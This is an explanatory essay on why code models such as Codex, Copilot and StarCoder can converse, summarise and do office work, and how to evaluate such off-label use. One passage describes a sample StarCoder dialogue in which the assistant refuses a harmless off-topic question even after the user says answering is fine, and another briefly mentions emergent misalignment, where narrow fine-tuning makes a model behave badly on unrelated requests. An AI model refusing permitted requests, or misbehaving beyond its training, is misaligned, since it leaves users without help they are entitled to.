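# Using code models for tasks they were not designed for

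## What a code model is and what counts as off-label use

In early 2022, a programmer got GitHub Copilot, a product for completing computer code, to answer a question he had typed into an empty text file. Copilot answered only after he added a speaker's name or laid the text out as questions and answers, as Ido reported in *Github Copilot Wants to Play Chess Instead of Code*.

At that time, Copilot ran on a code model, which is a language model whose training focuses on source code. Developers offer code models, and the products built on them, for programming, but people also use them to hold conversations, summarise documents, write verse and do office work. Most of the evidence about these products concerns programming, which is a problem for anyone who has to judge whether they are good enough or safe enough for other uses.

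### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. In an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*, a model given "the cat sat on the" will almost certainly suggest "mat". The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or stretches of blank space, and each has its own number in the model's vocabulary. The model assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process produces both English and Python.

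Training adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers inside it, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The usual penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7, and if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The formula doesn't depend on subject matter, so developers can apply it unchanged to novels, tax law or source code.

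Developers usually train a code model in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, uses a broad mixture of text, from which the model learns, for example, that "The capital of France is" tends to be followed by "Paris". Fine-tuning then trains the same model further on a narrower set of data. After enough Python files, it learns that "def add(a, b):" tends to be followed by "return a + b".

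OpenAI's Codex, the model family behind the first Copilot, illustrates how much fine-tuning can change a model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters from OpenAI's general GPT-3 family on a further 100 billion tokens. The data were 159 gigabytes of Python filtered from 54 million public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They then tested the models on 164 hand-written problems. Each gave the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and small test programs checked whether the model's code worked. With one attempt per problem, the 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none, and Codex solved 28.8%. A second round of fine-tuning, on correct standalone functions only, raised that to 37.7%.

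OpenAI made Codex by training a model on ordinary prose and then on code, so Ido was wrong to believe that it had learned from code alone.

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good answers, such as "Summarise this email in one sentence" followed by a sentence that does so. Without it, a model merely continues the text. After "What is the capital of Peru?" a plausible continuation is "What is the capital of Chile?", because lists of quiz questions look like that. This is probably why Ido didn't get a useful answer to his bare question. Once the file had a question-and-answer layout, an answer became the likely continuation. Instruction tuning makes most such tricks unnecessary for users of current assistants.

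### Model, assistant and agent

People use "code model" to mean three different things, and product names add to the confusion. In 2021 "Codex" was a family of models. By January 2026, when Bolin published *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* on OpenAI's site, the company was using the name for a suite of software agents, including a command-line program that sends requests to a separate model. A claim that Codex can summarise a contract is therefore unclear unless it specifies which Codex it means.

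The model by itself takes in tokens and gives out probabilities. It has no window to type into and cannot open a file.

A coding assistant is a product that consists of a model, an interface, standing instructions and filters. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, the conversational version of Copilot, the product combines the user's question with context such as open files and earlier messages, sends it all to a language model and formats the reply. The card also says that a filter may block harmful content. The model in the product may differ from the one researchers described. Chen and colleagues say that a "distinct production version" of Codex powered Copilot, so their published scores are for a model closely related to the one Copilot's users had.

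A coding agent is an assistant that can also read and change files and run commands by itself. It can do this because of its harness, the program around the model, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) divides into the loop, tools, context management and guardrails. In Bolin's account of the loop, the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness performs the action, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. In one current pairing, shown on a slide in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, Claude Code is the harness and Claude Fable 5 is the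 model.

Each of the three can have its own intended use, meaning the tasks, users and settings that the developer names for it. GitHub offers Copilot Chat for coding questions, and OpenAI offers its command-line agent for making changes to software, but the models underneath are often general ones. Asking Copilot Chat for a soup recipe is therefore outside the product's intended use but may be well within the model's. Under the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks counts as general-purpose however its developer places it on the market, including as a programming tool.

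Layers from different suppliers can also be combined. Bolin notes that OpenAI's harness works with any service that follows the same interface, and GitHub lets organisations connect Copilot Chat to another supplier's model. GitHub leaves customers to check whether that model meets their own safety and quality requirements. In agent mode, some actions may still run on GitHub's built-in models, so a single session can use two models from two companies. A test result therefore holds for a particular combination of model and harness, and recording only the product name does not identify that combination.

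Much of an agent's specialisation is also just text that the user can replace. OpenAI's harness reads its standing instructions from a file the user chooses, or uses its built-in programming instructions if there is no such file. Users can also add tools that have little to do with software, such as Bolin's example, which fetches weather forecasts. Bolin points out that the harness's sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, covers only the harness's own command tool, so added tools have to supply their own protections. A user who turns a coding agent into an office assistant by connecting it to a mailbox and a calendar has therefore moved part of its work outside the sandbox.

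### What the medical analogy does and does not carry

Off-label use here means any use outside the intended use, whether harmless, useful or harmful. The term comes from medicine. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective for its intended uses before selling it. According to the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, doctors may then generally prescribe it for another use if they judge this medically appropriate for the patient, even though the FDA has not found it safe and effective for that use. Off-label use includes treating a different illness, giving the drug in a different form, such as a solution instead of a capsule, and giving a different dose. In software, changing the form is roughly like running the same model in another harness, and changing the dose is roughly like giving it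 the same kind of task at a hundred times the length.

Off-label use can become more common than approved use. The antidepressant trazodone has been approved since 1981, but only for depression. Using a national household survey, Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025) estimated in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, and that at least 85% of these were off-label, mostly for insomnia. Whether it helps with insomnia is still disputed. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against it, while two systematic reviews found it effective. Patients and insurers spent about $195 million on trazodone for insomnia that year, roughly ten times the typical cost of a trial that could have tested it. Nobody had a strong reason to pay for the trial, least of all the manufacturers, who would have risked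 losing sales if it went badly. Widespread use had not produced the missing evidence, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to do so for a coding assistant that many office workers use to write letters.

The analogy carries over best on the limits of evidence, because what a developer learned about one use may not hold for the next, even where the reasoning from one to the other looks sound. Kadiyala and colleagues recall that doctors began prescribing hormone replacement therapy, which was approved for symptoms of the menopause, to prevent heart disease. Observational data supported this use, but a randomised trial then found that the treatment raised the incidence of heart disease and breast cancer. *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs* points out that a missing approval does not make a drug harmful for the purpose in question either. The same article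 cites several studies that found more adverse reactions in off-label than in approved use, which is a reason to examine off-label uses more closely but does not show that any particular drug is harmful.

The analogy fails in other ways too, most of which leave the user less protected. Usually no regulator has approved a coding assistant for its original purpose. The developer's statement of purpose reflects a design and marketing decision, and the developer chooses what testing to do, if any. Medical devices that contain AI are an exception because the FDA reviews their original purpose. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024) discusses off-label use in that stricter setting. Coding assistants also have no doctor between the product and the user. A user who wants a contract summarised is both prescriber and patient,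 and may be unable to tell a good summary from a bad one.

Marketing also differs. The FDA restricts drug companies to promoting approved uses, whereas GitHub itself published a list of "unexpected yet valuable" uses for Copilot in 2022, including translating words into other languages and practising for job interviews. A drug also remains the same compound over the years, while the supplier of an assistant can change its underlying model without renaming the product.

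The term has nonetheless had some use in AI policy for years. Commenters from UC Berkeley, responding to a draft of the US government's AI risk framework, used "off label" for foreseeable uses beyond what a developer or deployer intended, and they wanted organisations to list the beneficial ones as well as the abuses. Health professionals disagree about how freely such uses should be allowed. In the pilot survey *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, some respondents thought that restricting AI to its designed purpose would stifle innovation, and one suggested an off-label approval. Others replied that the designed purpose is the one most likely to have been evaluated.

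### Four senses of "not designed for"

The phrase "it was not designed for that" can express at least four different complaints, and they call for different responses.

A use may be off-label because it lies outside what the developer trained the model for. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex to write Python functions, so asking it for a sonnet is off-label in this sense. This is only weak evidence about whether Codex can write one, because it was fine-tuned from a general language model, and the aim of fine-tuning doesn't cover what the model learned in earlier training.

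A use may instead lie outside what the company sells the product for. The soup recipe is one example, and asking Copilot Chat to summarise a news article is another. GitHub warns that answers on non-coding topics may be "irrelevant or nonsensical", though the underlying model may handle the request well. This boundary is commercial and legal, and it can be unclear. The AI Act bases a system's intended purpose on its instructions, technical documentation and promotional material, so a company blog post that recommends a new use might, on a plain reading, widen the purpose that the company is responsible for.

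Another kind of off-label use is use outside what anyone has tested, which can happen entirely within programming. The 164 problems of Chen and colleagues each require one standalone function. A programmer who has the model change twenty connected files is using it for its stated purpose, but scores on those problems are rather weak evidence of how well it will do. This is the easiest of the four kinds to overlook, because the request looks ordinary. It is often the most important for an evaluator, because it directly concerns the evidence for how well the model works.

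Finally, the terms of use may forbid the task. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's acceptable-use policy bars customers from filtering job applications with its assistant Copilot, but an employee screens CVs with it anyway. Of the four cases, only this one is misuse by definition, even if the model does the task well and someone has tested it. Such use can also shift legal responsibility, because under the AI Act a company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, possibly without noticing.

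The Act uses "misuse" more broadly. Its term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use that departs from the intended purpose and may result from foreseeable human behaviour, which would include the soup recipe. Here, "misuse" means only breaking the terms, and "off-label" describes any other use outside the intended purpose, without implying blame.

### The questions for an evaluator

The framework that the Berkeley commenters were responding to now exists as NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is revising it. It asks organisations to document a system's intended purposes, to anticipate the risks of use beyond them, and to record how far test results generalise past the conditions of development. For a deployed coding assistant, that work comes down to seven questions, best taken in this order:

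1. Why can a model with this training do the other task at all?
2. What can the model do when someone searches properly for the prompts, examples or tools that bring an ability out (a search known as elicitation)?
3. What do people actually use the product for, and how often?
4. What goes wrong in those uses, and who bears the cost?
5. Which uses should the evaluator test when the stated purpose and the observed use differ?
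6. Given the results, should the operator restrict the new use, warn about it, or adopt it as an intended one?
7. How much of the answer rests on evidence, and how much on extrapolation from programming?

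## Why a model trained on code can talk and summarise

Codex could hold a conversation because OpenAI built it from a general language model, its training code contained a lot of English, and a model that predicts text can continue a question with an answer as it would continue any other document. Newer models can also converse because developers train them to answer requests of all kinds. Evaluators need to distinguish these causes, since each gives different grounds for trusting or distrusting a product outside programming.

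### What Codex inherited from GPT-3

Chen and colleagues started from GPT-3 because the problems they planned to test Codex on were described in English. They expected a model that already handled English well to do better than one starting from random parameters. The model that started from GPT-3 learned faster but ended up no better. This surprised them, and they suggested that the code dataset might be so large that the head start stopped mattering.

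Fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to create Codex took about as much computation as the model's original training, so it was closer to a second pretraining than to the light adjustment the term suggests. Chen and colleagues put the original training at hundreds of petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

Codex's ability to converse plausibly comes from GPT-3, but it is hard to tell how much of it does. The published comparison of starting points doesn't settle this because it tested programming, and two models can solve the same number of Python problems while differing greatly in how well they summarise a news article. If Codex can name the capital of Peru, it more likely learned this from GPT-3's books and web pages than from Python files. But such long training on code could also have overwritten what the model had learned before.

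Codex inherited its vocabulary of tokens from GPT-3. These tokens suit ordinary prose but work rather badly for code, mainly because code contains so much blank space. Chen and colleagues added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, which cut the number of tokens needed for a piece of code by about 30%, but otherwise left the vocabulary unchanged.

### The English inside code collections

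A code model that was not built from a model trained on prose makes a cleaner test, and *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes one. BigCode, an open research collaboration, trained StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, then on another 35 billion tokens of Python to make StarCoder. All the data came from The Stack, a collection of permissively licensed GitHub material, so StarCoder learned its English from GitHub.

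There was a lot of it to learn from. These are some of the larger parts of the training data, after filtering and weighting:

| Data | Size | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 86.9 GB | 11.3% |
| Markdown | 74.9 GB | 9.8% |
| JavaScript | 64.7 GB | 8.4% |
| Python | 60.4 GB | 7.9% |
| GitHub issues | 54.4 GB | 7.1% |
| Git commits | 32.0 GB | 4.2% |
| HTML | 29.4 GB | 3.8% |
| Jupyter notebooks | 13.1 GB | 1.7% |

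Markdown, the simple markup programmers use for manuals and project descriptions, made up more of the training data than Python did. Li and colleagues estimate that roughly 20% of the training tokens were natural language, counting Markdown, issues, notebooks and web pages. That is about 200 billion tokens, twice the total used to fine-tune Codex on code. The estimate may be too high because manuals contain code samples, or too low because it leaves out the comments inside program files.

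The issues matter most for conversation. An issue is a discussion thread attached to a software project, in which somebody reports a fault or asks for help and other people reply. The collection held about 30.9 million of them. The researchers removed comments by bots, dropped threads that were not in English and mostly kept threads with at least two participants. To protect privacy, they replaced each user name with a number showing when that person joined the thread relative to the others. This produced a very large set of English conversations with every speaker labelled. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the next version of the model kept this layout.

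In one example, the prompt was an issue whose author could not train a text classifier because their graphics card had run out of memory. StarCoderBase continued the thread with a comment from a second participant, who said hello, explained that the software library was not at fault and suggested freeing some memory or processing the data in smaller batches. The model produced a helpful reply because such replies tend to come next in issue threads, although nobody had trained it to help users.

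Code collections also contain examples of requests being carried out. In a notebook, a paragraph of explanation usually comes before the code it describes, and Li and colleagues call the two together "a natural instruction pair". A commit, which records one change to a program, includes the old code, a short message and the new code. Given a function and the message "add type hints to function", StarCoderBase produced the first line of the function with the hints added.

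People on GitHub ask and answer questions, apologise and explain, but mostly about software. StarCoderBase scored 34.2% on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. So a model trained on code probably learns how conversations work better than it learns law or history.

### A conversation as a text to continue

A list of quiz questions is only one kind of document that can open with "What is the capital of Peru?" The question might also stand on a page of questions and answers, where "Lima" comes next, or above a paragraph about the coast in a travel article. The probability of the next token is a weighted average over these possibilities:

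*P*(next token) = Σ *P*(kind of document) × *P*(next token in that kind of document)

Both probabilities on the right depend on the text so far. The formula is only a way of reasoning about the output, and the model need not compute anything in this form. With some invented numbers, it shows what a format contributes:

| Kind of document | Weight after the bare question | Weight after a "Q: … A:" layout | Chance that "Lima" comes next |
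|---|---|---|---|
| List of questions | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Questions with answers | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Anything else | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Overall chance of "Lima" | 0.17 | 0.76 | |

The last column is the same in both cases. The layout changes only the kind of document the text resembles. It doesn't teach the model anything about Peru or change its parameters.

Suppose the whole prompt is "Q: What is the capital of France? A: Paris. Q: What is the capital of Peru? A:". Because the prompt ends with "A:", an answer is by far the most likely continuation. The example about France also sets the format of the answer, which is one word and a full stop. On the first run, the model gives "Lima" a high probability, and the software appends it to the text. On the second run, the text includes "Lima", and a full stop is likely because the earlier answer ended with one.

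On the third run, the most likely continuation is "Q:", because the text so far alternates between questions and answers. If the software does not stop there, the model will make up another question and then answer it. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with Python. Codex would finish the requested function and then write others, so their software cut off the output as soon as a new function, class or comment began. A chat product needs a similar rule to stop the model before it writes the user's next message.

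Ido got an answer by adding either "A:" or a speaker's name, so Copilot's failure to respond to his bare question was poor evidence of what the model could do. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured something similar in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They gave Llama-2-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, a request and two good answers, one to that request and one to a different request. The model assigned the right answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time before any instruction tuning and 77.4% of the time after it. The untuned model matched answers to requests at least as well as the tuned one, but it gave even higher probability to text that was not an answer.

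BigCode's researchers used the same trick on a larger scale to turn StarCoder into a technical assistant. They adapted a prompt by Anthropic, an AI company, that begins by introducing a series of dialogues between various people and a helpful, polite and honest AI assistant. Sample dialogues follow, with labels for the human and the assistant. In the StarCoder version, the assistant writes a function and then tests for it, finds a bug, translates a line of Python into Java and works out how many loaves a bakery has left. When a user's question comes after these dialogues, the most likely continuation is a reply from the assistant they portray. The long prompt fit because StarCoder could process about 8,000 tokens at once.

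Li and colleagues were surprised at how well this worked without instruction tuning, though they called the result "somewhat capable yet brittle". The model sometimes proposed wrong solutions, stated false facts or made offensive comments.

In one of the sample dialogues for the StarCoder assistant, a person asks whether it would rather have pizza or a burger for lunch. The assistant declines to answer because it is designed for technical support, and declines again when the person says that going beyond its design would be fine. The person then asks for a Python function that picks pizza or a burger at random, and the assistant writes one. The researchers wrote these replies themselves, as a pattern for the model to continue. The assistant's intended use was therefore defined largely by a few lines of sample dialogue, which anybody running the model with a different prompt would leave out.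 When an assistant of this kind refuses an off-topic question, it may be doing so only because of its prompt.

### Why "summary:" works

Summarising works the same way. If the prompt contains only a news article, the most likely continuation is more of the article or the start of the next one. Adding "Summary:" at the end makes a short restatement more likely, because that label comes just before one in reports, digests and bug tracker forms.

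Summarising also requires the model to recall less than the question about Peru does. The answer "Lima" has to come from the model's parameters, while the names and figures for a summary are already in the prompt. This may be why summarising is a natural off-label task for a code model, even one trained on few newspapers. It still has to select the right points and avoid adding false ones, and there is no guarantee that it will do either.

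If continuation is the right explanation, the order of text in the training data should matter, and Codex offers some evidence that it does. In Python files, the short description of a function, called a docstring, comes before the function's code. Chen and colleagues found that Codex could write code from a description, but that it was "not easy to induce" it to write the description from the code. Describing what a piece of code does is a kind of summarising, and the training data rarely had code followed by its description.

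They therefore built a training set in which the description came last, and fine-tuned a separate model on it. Because no program could check whether a description was right, they graded ten descriptions by hand for each of the 164 test problems, and accepted 20.3%. The matching model for writing code solved 32.2% of the problems with one attempt at the same sampling setting. Some descriptions left out an important detail, such as the number of decimal places. Others ignored the code and described a problem the model had invented from the function's name. A few imitated the comments of careless programmers, such as "I just found this function online."

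The quality of a prompt also affects the continuation. When Chen and colleagues put subtle bugs in a prompt's code, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when instructed to write correct code, and the gap was wider in larger models. A file that already contains bugs tends to continue with more of them. By the same reasoning, a carelessly written request for a letter could produce a worse letter, although this extrapolates from programming.

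### General answers from narrow fine-tuning

A prompt can supply the missing format for one session, and Hewitt and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can supply it permanently, even when the training data cover only one narrow task and nobody intends to create a general assistant.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on one kind of data at a time. The code set paired 374 short requests with matching Python programs. The other sets held school mathematics problems, recipes, poems and chess games. The researchers then gave the models general requests from AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares two answers and picks the better one, with a correction for length. Each fine-tuned model was compared with a version of the same base model that had undergone ordinary instruction tuning on 1,030 varied examples. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally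 good.

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Requests for Python | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the American states got their names, all the models except the one trained on chess gave more or less sensible answers in prose. The chess model produced a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves, so the start of the output is very predictable. The other models' answers showed small traces of their training. The recipe model began its answer with a hyphen, as if listing ingredients, and the mathematics model tended to finish with four hash signs and a number, as every worked solution in its training data had.

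A further experiment suggests why so little training is enough. The researchers left Llama-2-7B untouched and multiplied its probabilities by those of a tiny hand-written model:

*p*(token) ∝ *p*_base(token) × *p*_rules(token)

The hand-written part had three rules, which made an ending more likely as the answer grew longer, discouraged repetition and shifted the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. The rules contained no information about any topic, yet the model combined with them won 24.4% of its comparisons, more than the same model won after fine-tuning on Python. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. A fairly simple change in which continuations a model favours apparently accounts for most of the difference between completing text and giving passable answers.

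This is good evidence that narrow training can bring out general answers, but the evidence for code is weaker. A win rate of 16.9% means losing about five out of six comparisons, and the competing model was small and lightly tuned. Llama-2's developers may also have included instruction data in its pretraining, which would make the result less surprising. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include such data, but training on Python raised its win rate by less than six percentage points. Hewitt and colleagues treat a win rate above roughly 10% as typical of reasonable responses, and OLMo's was 10.4%.

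The experiment's results don't apply directly to the first Codex model either, because the Python examples were requests paired with answers, whereas Codex learned from whole files. Codex's second round of fine-tuning, on correct standalone functions, is a closer match. Each example paired a description with a solution, and Chen and colleagues applied the training penalty only to the solution, as in instruction tuning. That round may have made the model better at answering in general, but they tested it only on code.

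Hewitt and colleagues conclude that someone who adapts a model to one task should not count on it to stick to that task when a request looks unlike the training data, and should test it as thoroughly as a general chatbot. Fine-tuning on code is therefore a poor way to confine a coding assistant to code. The spread beyond the training data also has a harmful form, called emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads a model to behave badly on unrelated requests.

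### What training on code costs

Narrow training can damage the content of a model's answers even if it preserves or brings out the general ability to answer. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by training Llama-2-7B on code. They used either continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python or instruction tuning on about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, repeated up to 16 times.

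The measure of forgetting was the average score on three multiple-choice tests unrelated to programming. The tests involve choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday event, identifying who or what a pronoun refers to, and answering school science questions. Random guessing would average about 0.33.

One study compared ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, with a method called LoRA, which trains far fewer. LoRA freezes each large table of parameters *W* and learns only a correction to it, making the new table *W* + γ*AB*, where γ is a fixed scaling factor and *A* and *B* are two much thinner tables. The width of the thin tables, called the rank, limits how much training can change the model. At rank 16, LoRA trains less than 1% as many numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 table as ordinary fine-tuning does.

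After training on 20 billion tokens of Python, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on the general tests, and the LoRA model with rank 256 scored 0.617. After instruction tuning on code, full fine-tuning scored 0.414, which is close to guessing, and LoRA with rank 64 scored 0.509. Longer training generally caused more forgetting. The models that forgot more had usually learned more. After the Python training, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of the programming problems from the Codex paper, and LoRA solved 22.4%. In instruction tuning, though, LoRA with rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code and forgot less.

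Biderman and colleagues found that code caused more forgetting than mathematics. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that a Qwen model specialised in mathematics forgot significantly more than one specialised in code, though continued pretraining caused little to moderate forgetting overall. Both findings could hold if the composition of the data matters more than its subject. The mathematics dataset in the earlier study was mostly English sentences, and it caused the least forgetting of the four datasets. An evaluator who knows only that a model had extra training on code therefore can't predict how much general ability it lost.

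The 2025 study also found less forgetting in larger models. Including a few worked examples in the prompt restored some of the lost performance, so some of the knowledge was evidently still there but harder to bring out. Training on a specialism rarely improved performance on anything else.

More recent models can be lightly fine-tuned with only small drops in their other abilities. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write FORM, a specialised language for algebra, using a memory-saving variant of LoRA that trained only 0.5% of the parameters. The model's score fell from 76.5% to 73.9% on MMLU, from 92.0% to 90.5% on school mathematics, and from 63.4% to 62.8% on the programming problems from the Codex paper.

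The researchers take this as confirmation that their method prevents serious forgetting, which is fair for the abilities they tested. The last two drops were three problems out of 200 and one out of 164, so they could easily be noise. The drop on MMLU was about 240 questions out of 9,183 and is probably real. Neither these tests nor Biderman's main measure of forgetting involved a conversation or a summary, so a model could keep its multiple-choice scores and still get worse at writing letters.

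The simplest way to protect a model's language skills is to keep other material in the training data. Biderman and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a popular mixture of code, mathematics, conversations, summarising and other language tasks. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both improved on the base model, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

### The case of code-davinci-002

OpenAI's code-davinci-002 seems to be a much more dramatic example of a code model that learned to talk. OpenAI sold it for programming, and people have often reported that it was the base of the company's later text models, and so an ancestor of ChatGPT.

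The claim goes back to an index of models that OpenAI wrote for researchers and no longer publishes. A copy on scuttle.klotz.me describes code-davinci-002 as a base model "good for pure code-completion tasks" and text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model "based on code-davinci-002". InstructGPT was OpenAI's name for models trained to follow instructions. The copy lists text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 as a further improvement, optimised for chat.

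This claim is less well documented than its frequent repetition suggests. Scrapbox's *GPT-3.5* reproduces the opening of the same index and its address on OpenAI's site, which supports the view that the copy is genuine, but the excerpt stops before the line about ancestry. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, the notice withdrawing text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from January 4, 2024, lists both among the company's older models without explaining how they were made. The lineage is probably right, but the evidence for it is a second-hand copy, unconfirmed by any document that OpenAI still endorses.

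OpenAI's index said that the whole GPT-3.5 series, including code-davinci-002, was trained on "a blend of text and code", so the model's abilities don't show that training on code produces conversation. Despite its name, code-davinci-002 was a general model. It was also not the Codex of the 2021 paper, which had 12 billion parameters, since Li and colleagues list code-davinci-002 at 175 billion. In their comparison, it scored about as well on several reasoning tests as text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned for conversation. One would expect similar scores because the two models are closely related.

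For an evaluator, the case mainly shows that a model's name can mislead. "Code" in the name may refer to the model's training data, its place in a price list or the developer's intended use, and only the training data helps explain why the model can talk.

### Why a coding agent can do office work

Getting an answer out of Copilot took a trick in 2022, but by 2026 developers intend their coding agents to answer. Many of these agents use general models trained on requests to explain, translate, draft and summarise as well as requests for code. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues noted that developers were increasingly putting instruction data into pretraining itself. Even if the product page mentions only software, a current agent that writes a decent letter can usually do so because its developer trained the model to write letters, rather than because of the prose in GitHub's issue threads.

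The rest of the explanation is that the harness lets the model run the code it writes. In an early test of this, Li and colleagues gave StarCoderBase school mathematics problems in words. It got 8.4% of them right when it reasoned in English, and 21.5% when it wrote a short Python program that the computer then ran. The model still had to work out what the problem was asking, but it no longer had to do the arithmetic. LLaMA-13B, a model trained mainly on ordinary text, did about equally well with both methods, getting 17.8% right in English and 16.9% with programs. Writing a program therefore helped more for the model that was better at code than at prose.

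An agent extends this from arithmetic to almost everything people do with files. Suppose an office worker has a folder of forty receipts from a business trip and wants an expense claim. The agent lists the folder, writes a small program to extract the text from each receipt, and runs it. Three receipts are photographs, so the program returns nothing for them, and the agent installs a tool that reads text from images. It then converts the currencies, adds up the amounts, writes a spreadsheet and drafts a covering email. The developer did not have to build an expenses feature, because a tool for programmers also has to list files, read them, calculate and write.

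Office software is well suited to being controlled by code. A modern Word document is a compressed folder of text files, a spreadsheet is much the same, and free libraries can read and write both. Programs can also send commands to calendars, mailboxes and many company databases. What an agent can do therefore depends on which files and programs it can reach and has permission to use, and on how well the model can write the code that connects them. A developer can't easily stop an agent from doing office work without also removing things programmers need.

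Running code helps the agent catch some of its mistakes. If a program fails, the error message goes back into the prompt, and the model can try again. Programmers often also have tests that check whether the code does what it should, but the expense claim has none. The agent would detect that three receipts had produced no text, but no error message would appear if it read 18.50 as 13.50 or counted a private dinner as a business one. Chen and colleagues had the same problem in 2021, when they could check Codex's programs automatically but had to read its descriptions one by one. Coding agents can attempt much more now that they can run code, but the automatic checks that make them dependable in programming cover only part of the new work.

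## Finding out what the model can do

A model's training can explain why it might manage a task it was not designed for, but someone has to try the task to find out how well the model does it. People usually start by playing with the product, which turns up abilities that a formal test would not have covered.

### Ido's Copilot experiment

Ido Nov, a developer at the machine-learning company DagsHub, wanted to play with GPT-3 but had no access to it, so he used Copilot instead when he reached the front of its waiting list. His screenshots date from January 9, 2022, and a copy of his post, *How I Broke GitHub Copilot, And Got It To Talk*, is dated the next day.

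Once he had got replies by using a speaker's name or a question-and-answer layout, he could keep a conversation going. Whenever he repeated a conversation, the replies differed slightly and took it in another direction. He then reversed Copilot's intended use by turning a coworker's code into English. Typing "Pseudo code:" after the code worked better than comments such as "The code above" and "A description of this code:". (Pseudocode outlines a program in more or less ordinary words.) This worked regularly, and he thought it might help people understand programs they hadn't written. When he typed "output:" after a function, Copilot gave the right result every time, though he didn't report how many times he tried.

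Copilot also continued number series, summarised Wikipedia pages, suggested ideas for blog posts and wrote verse. When Ido typed the opening of Robert Frost's "The Road Not Taken", Copilot continued with the lines it had memorised and then made up the rest. Ido invited his readers to guess where Frost's lines ended.

Ido labelled the speakers as a human and an AI and asked whether the model had "any dark intentions". The answers reassured him, but they are weak evidence because the model was only continuing a dialogue. Ido himself called it play-acting. He also noticed that the replies were reasonable with ordinary capitalisation, casual and excited in lower case, and rude in capitals. Copilot's code changed a little too, including the name of a function and the text used to test it.

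Ido wrongly thought that Codex had learned from code alone. Copilot may well have got its knowledge of Frost from GPT-3. The experiment therefore shows that the model still had enough general ability after long training on code for a curious user to find, but it isn't evidence that learning to program teaches a model poetry.

One success is enough to show that a product can do something, but anecdotes like these can't show how often it succeeds or whether another model would do better. Ido didn't say how many attempts he made or whether he checked the summaries against the Wikipedia pages. A reader who tried the same question-and-answer layout got worse answers. When asked where it was, Copilot answered "google.com", and it gave its name as "lin". Both reports can be true, but we can't tell from them what a typical user would have got.

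Readers also see only the examples that an author chooses to publish. Smitop was unusually frank about this in *How good is Codex?*, an early blog post about the model. One example showed Codex correctly filling in the missing line of a function. Smitop admitted picking it for its good result and added a more typical one, in which Codex returned the sum of two variables that didn't exist.

### From playing to testing

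Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding assistant can summarise the minutes of meetings. It can turn play into a test by adding a few rules:

1. Choose the tasks before seeing any output. The evaluator collects real minutes, including some long and confusing ones, and lists the points that a good summary of each must contain.
2. Vary the format. The evaluator tries several wordings, with and without a sample summary, and at least one layout that resembles the model's training data.
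3. Give the same minutes to a general model. If both do well, the task may simply be easy.
4. Repeat the runs, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random.
5. Record every attempt, including refusals and abandoned prompts, together with the model, the date and the settings.

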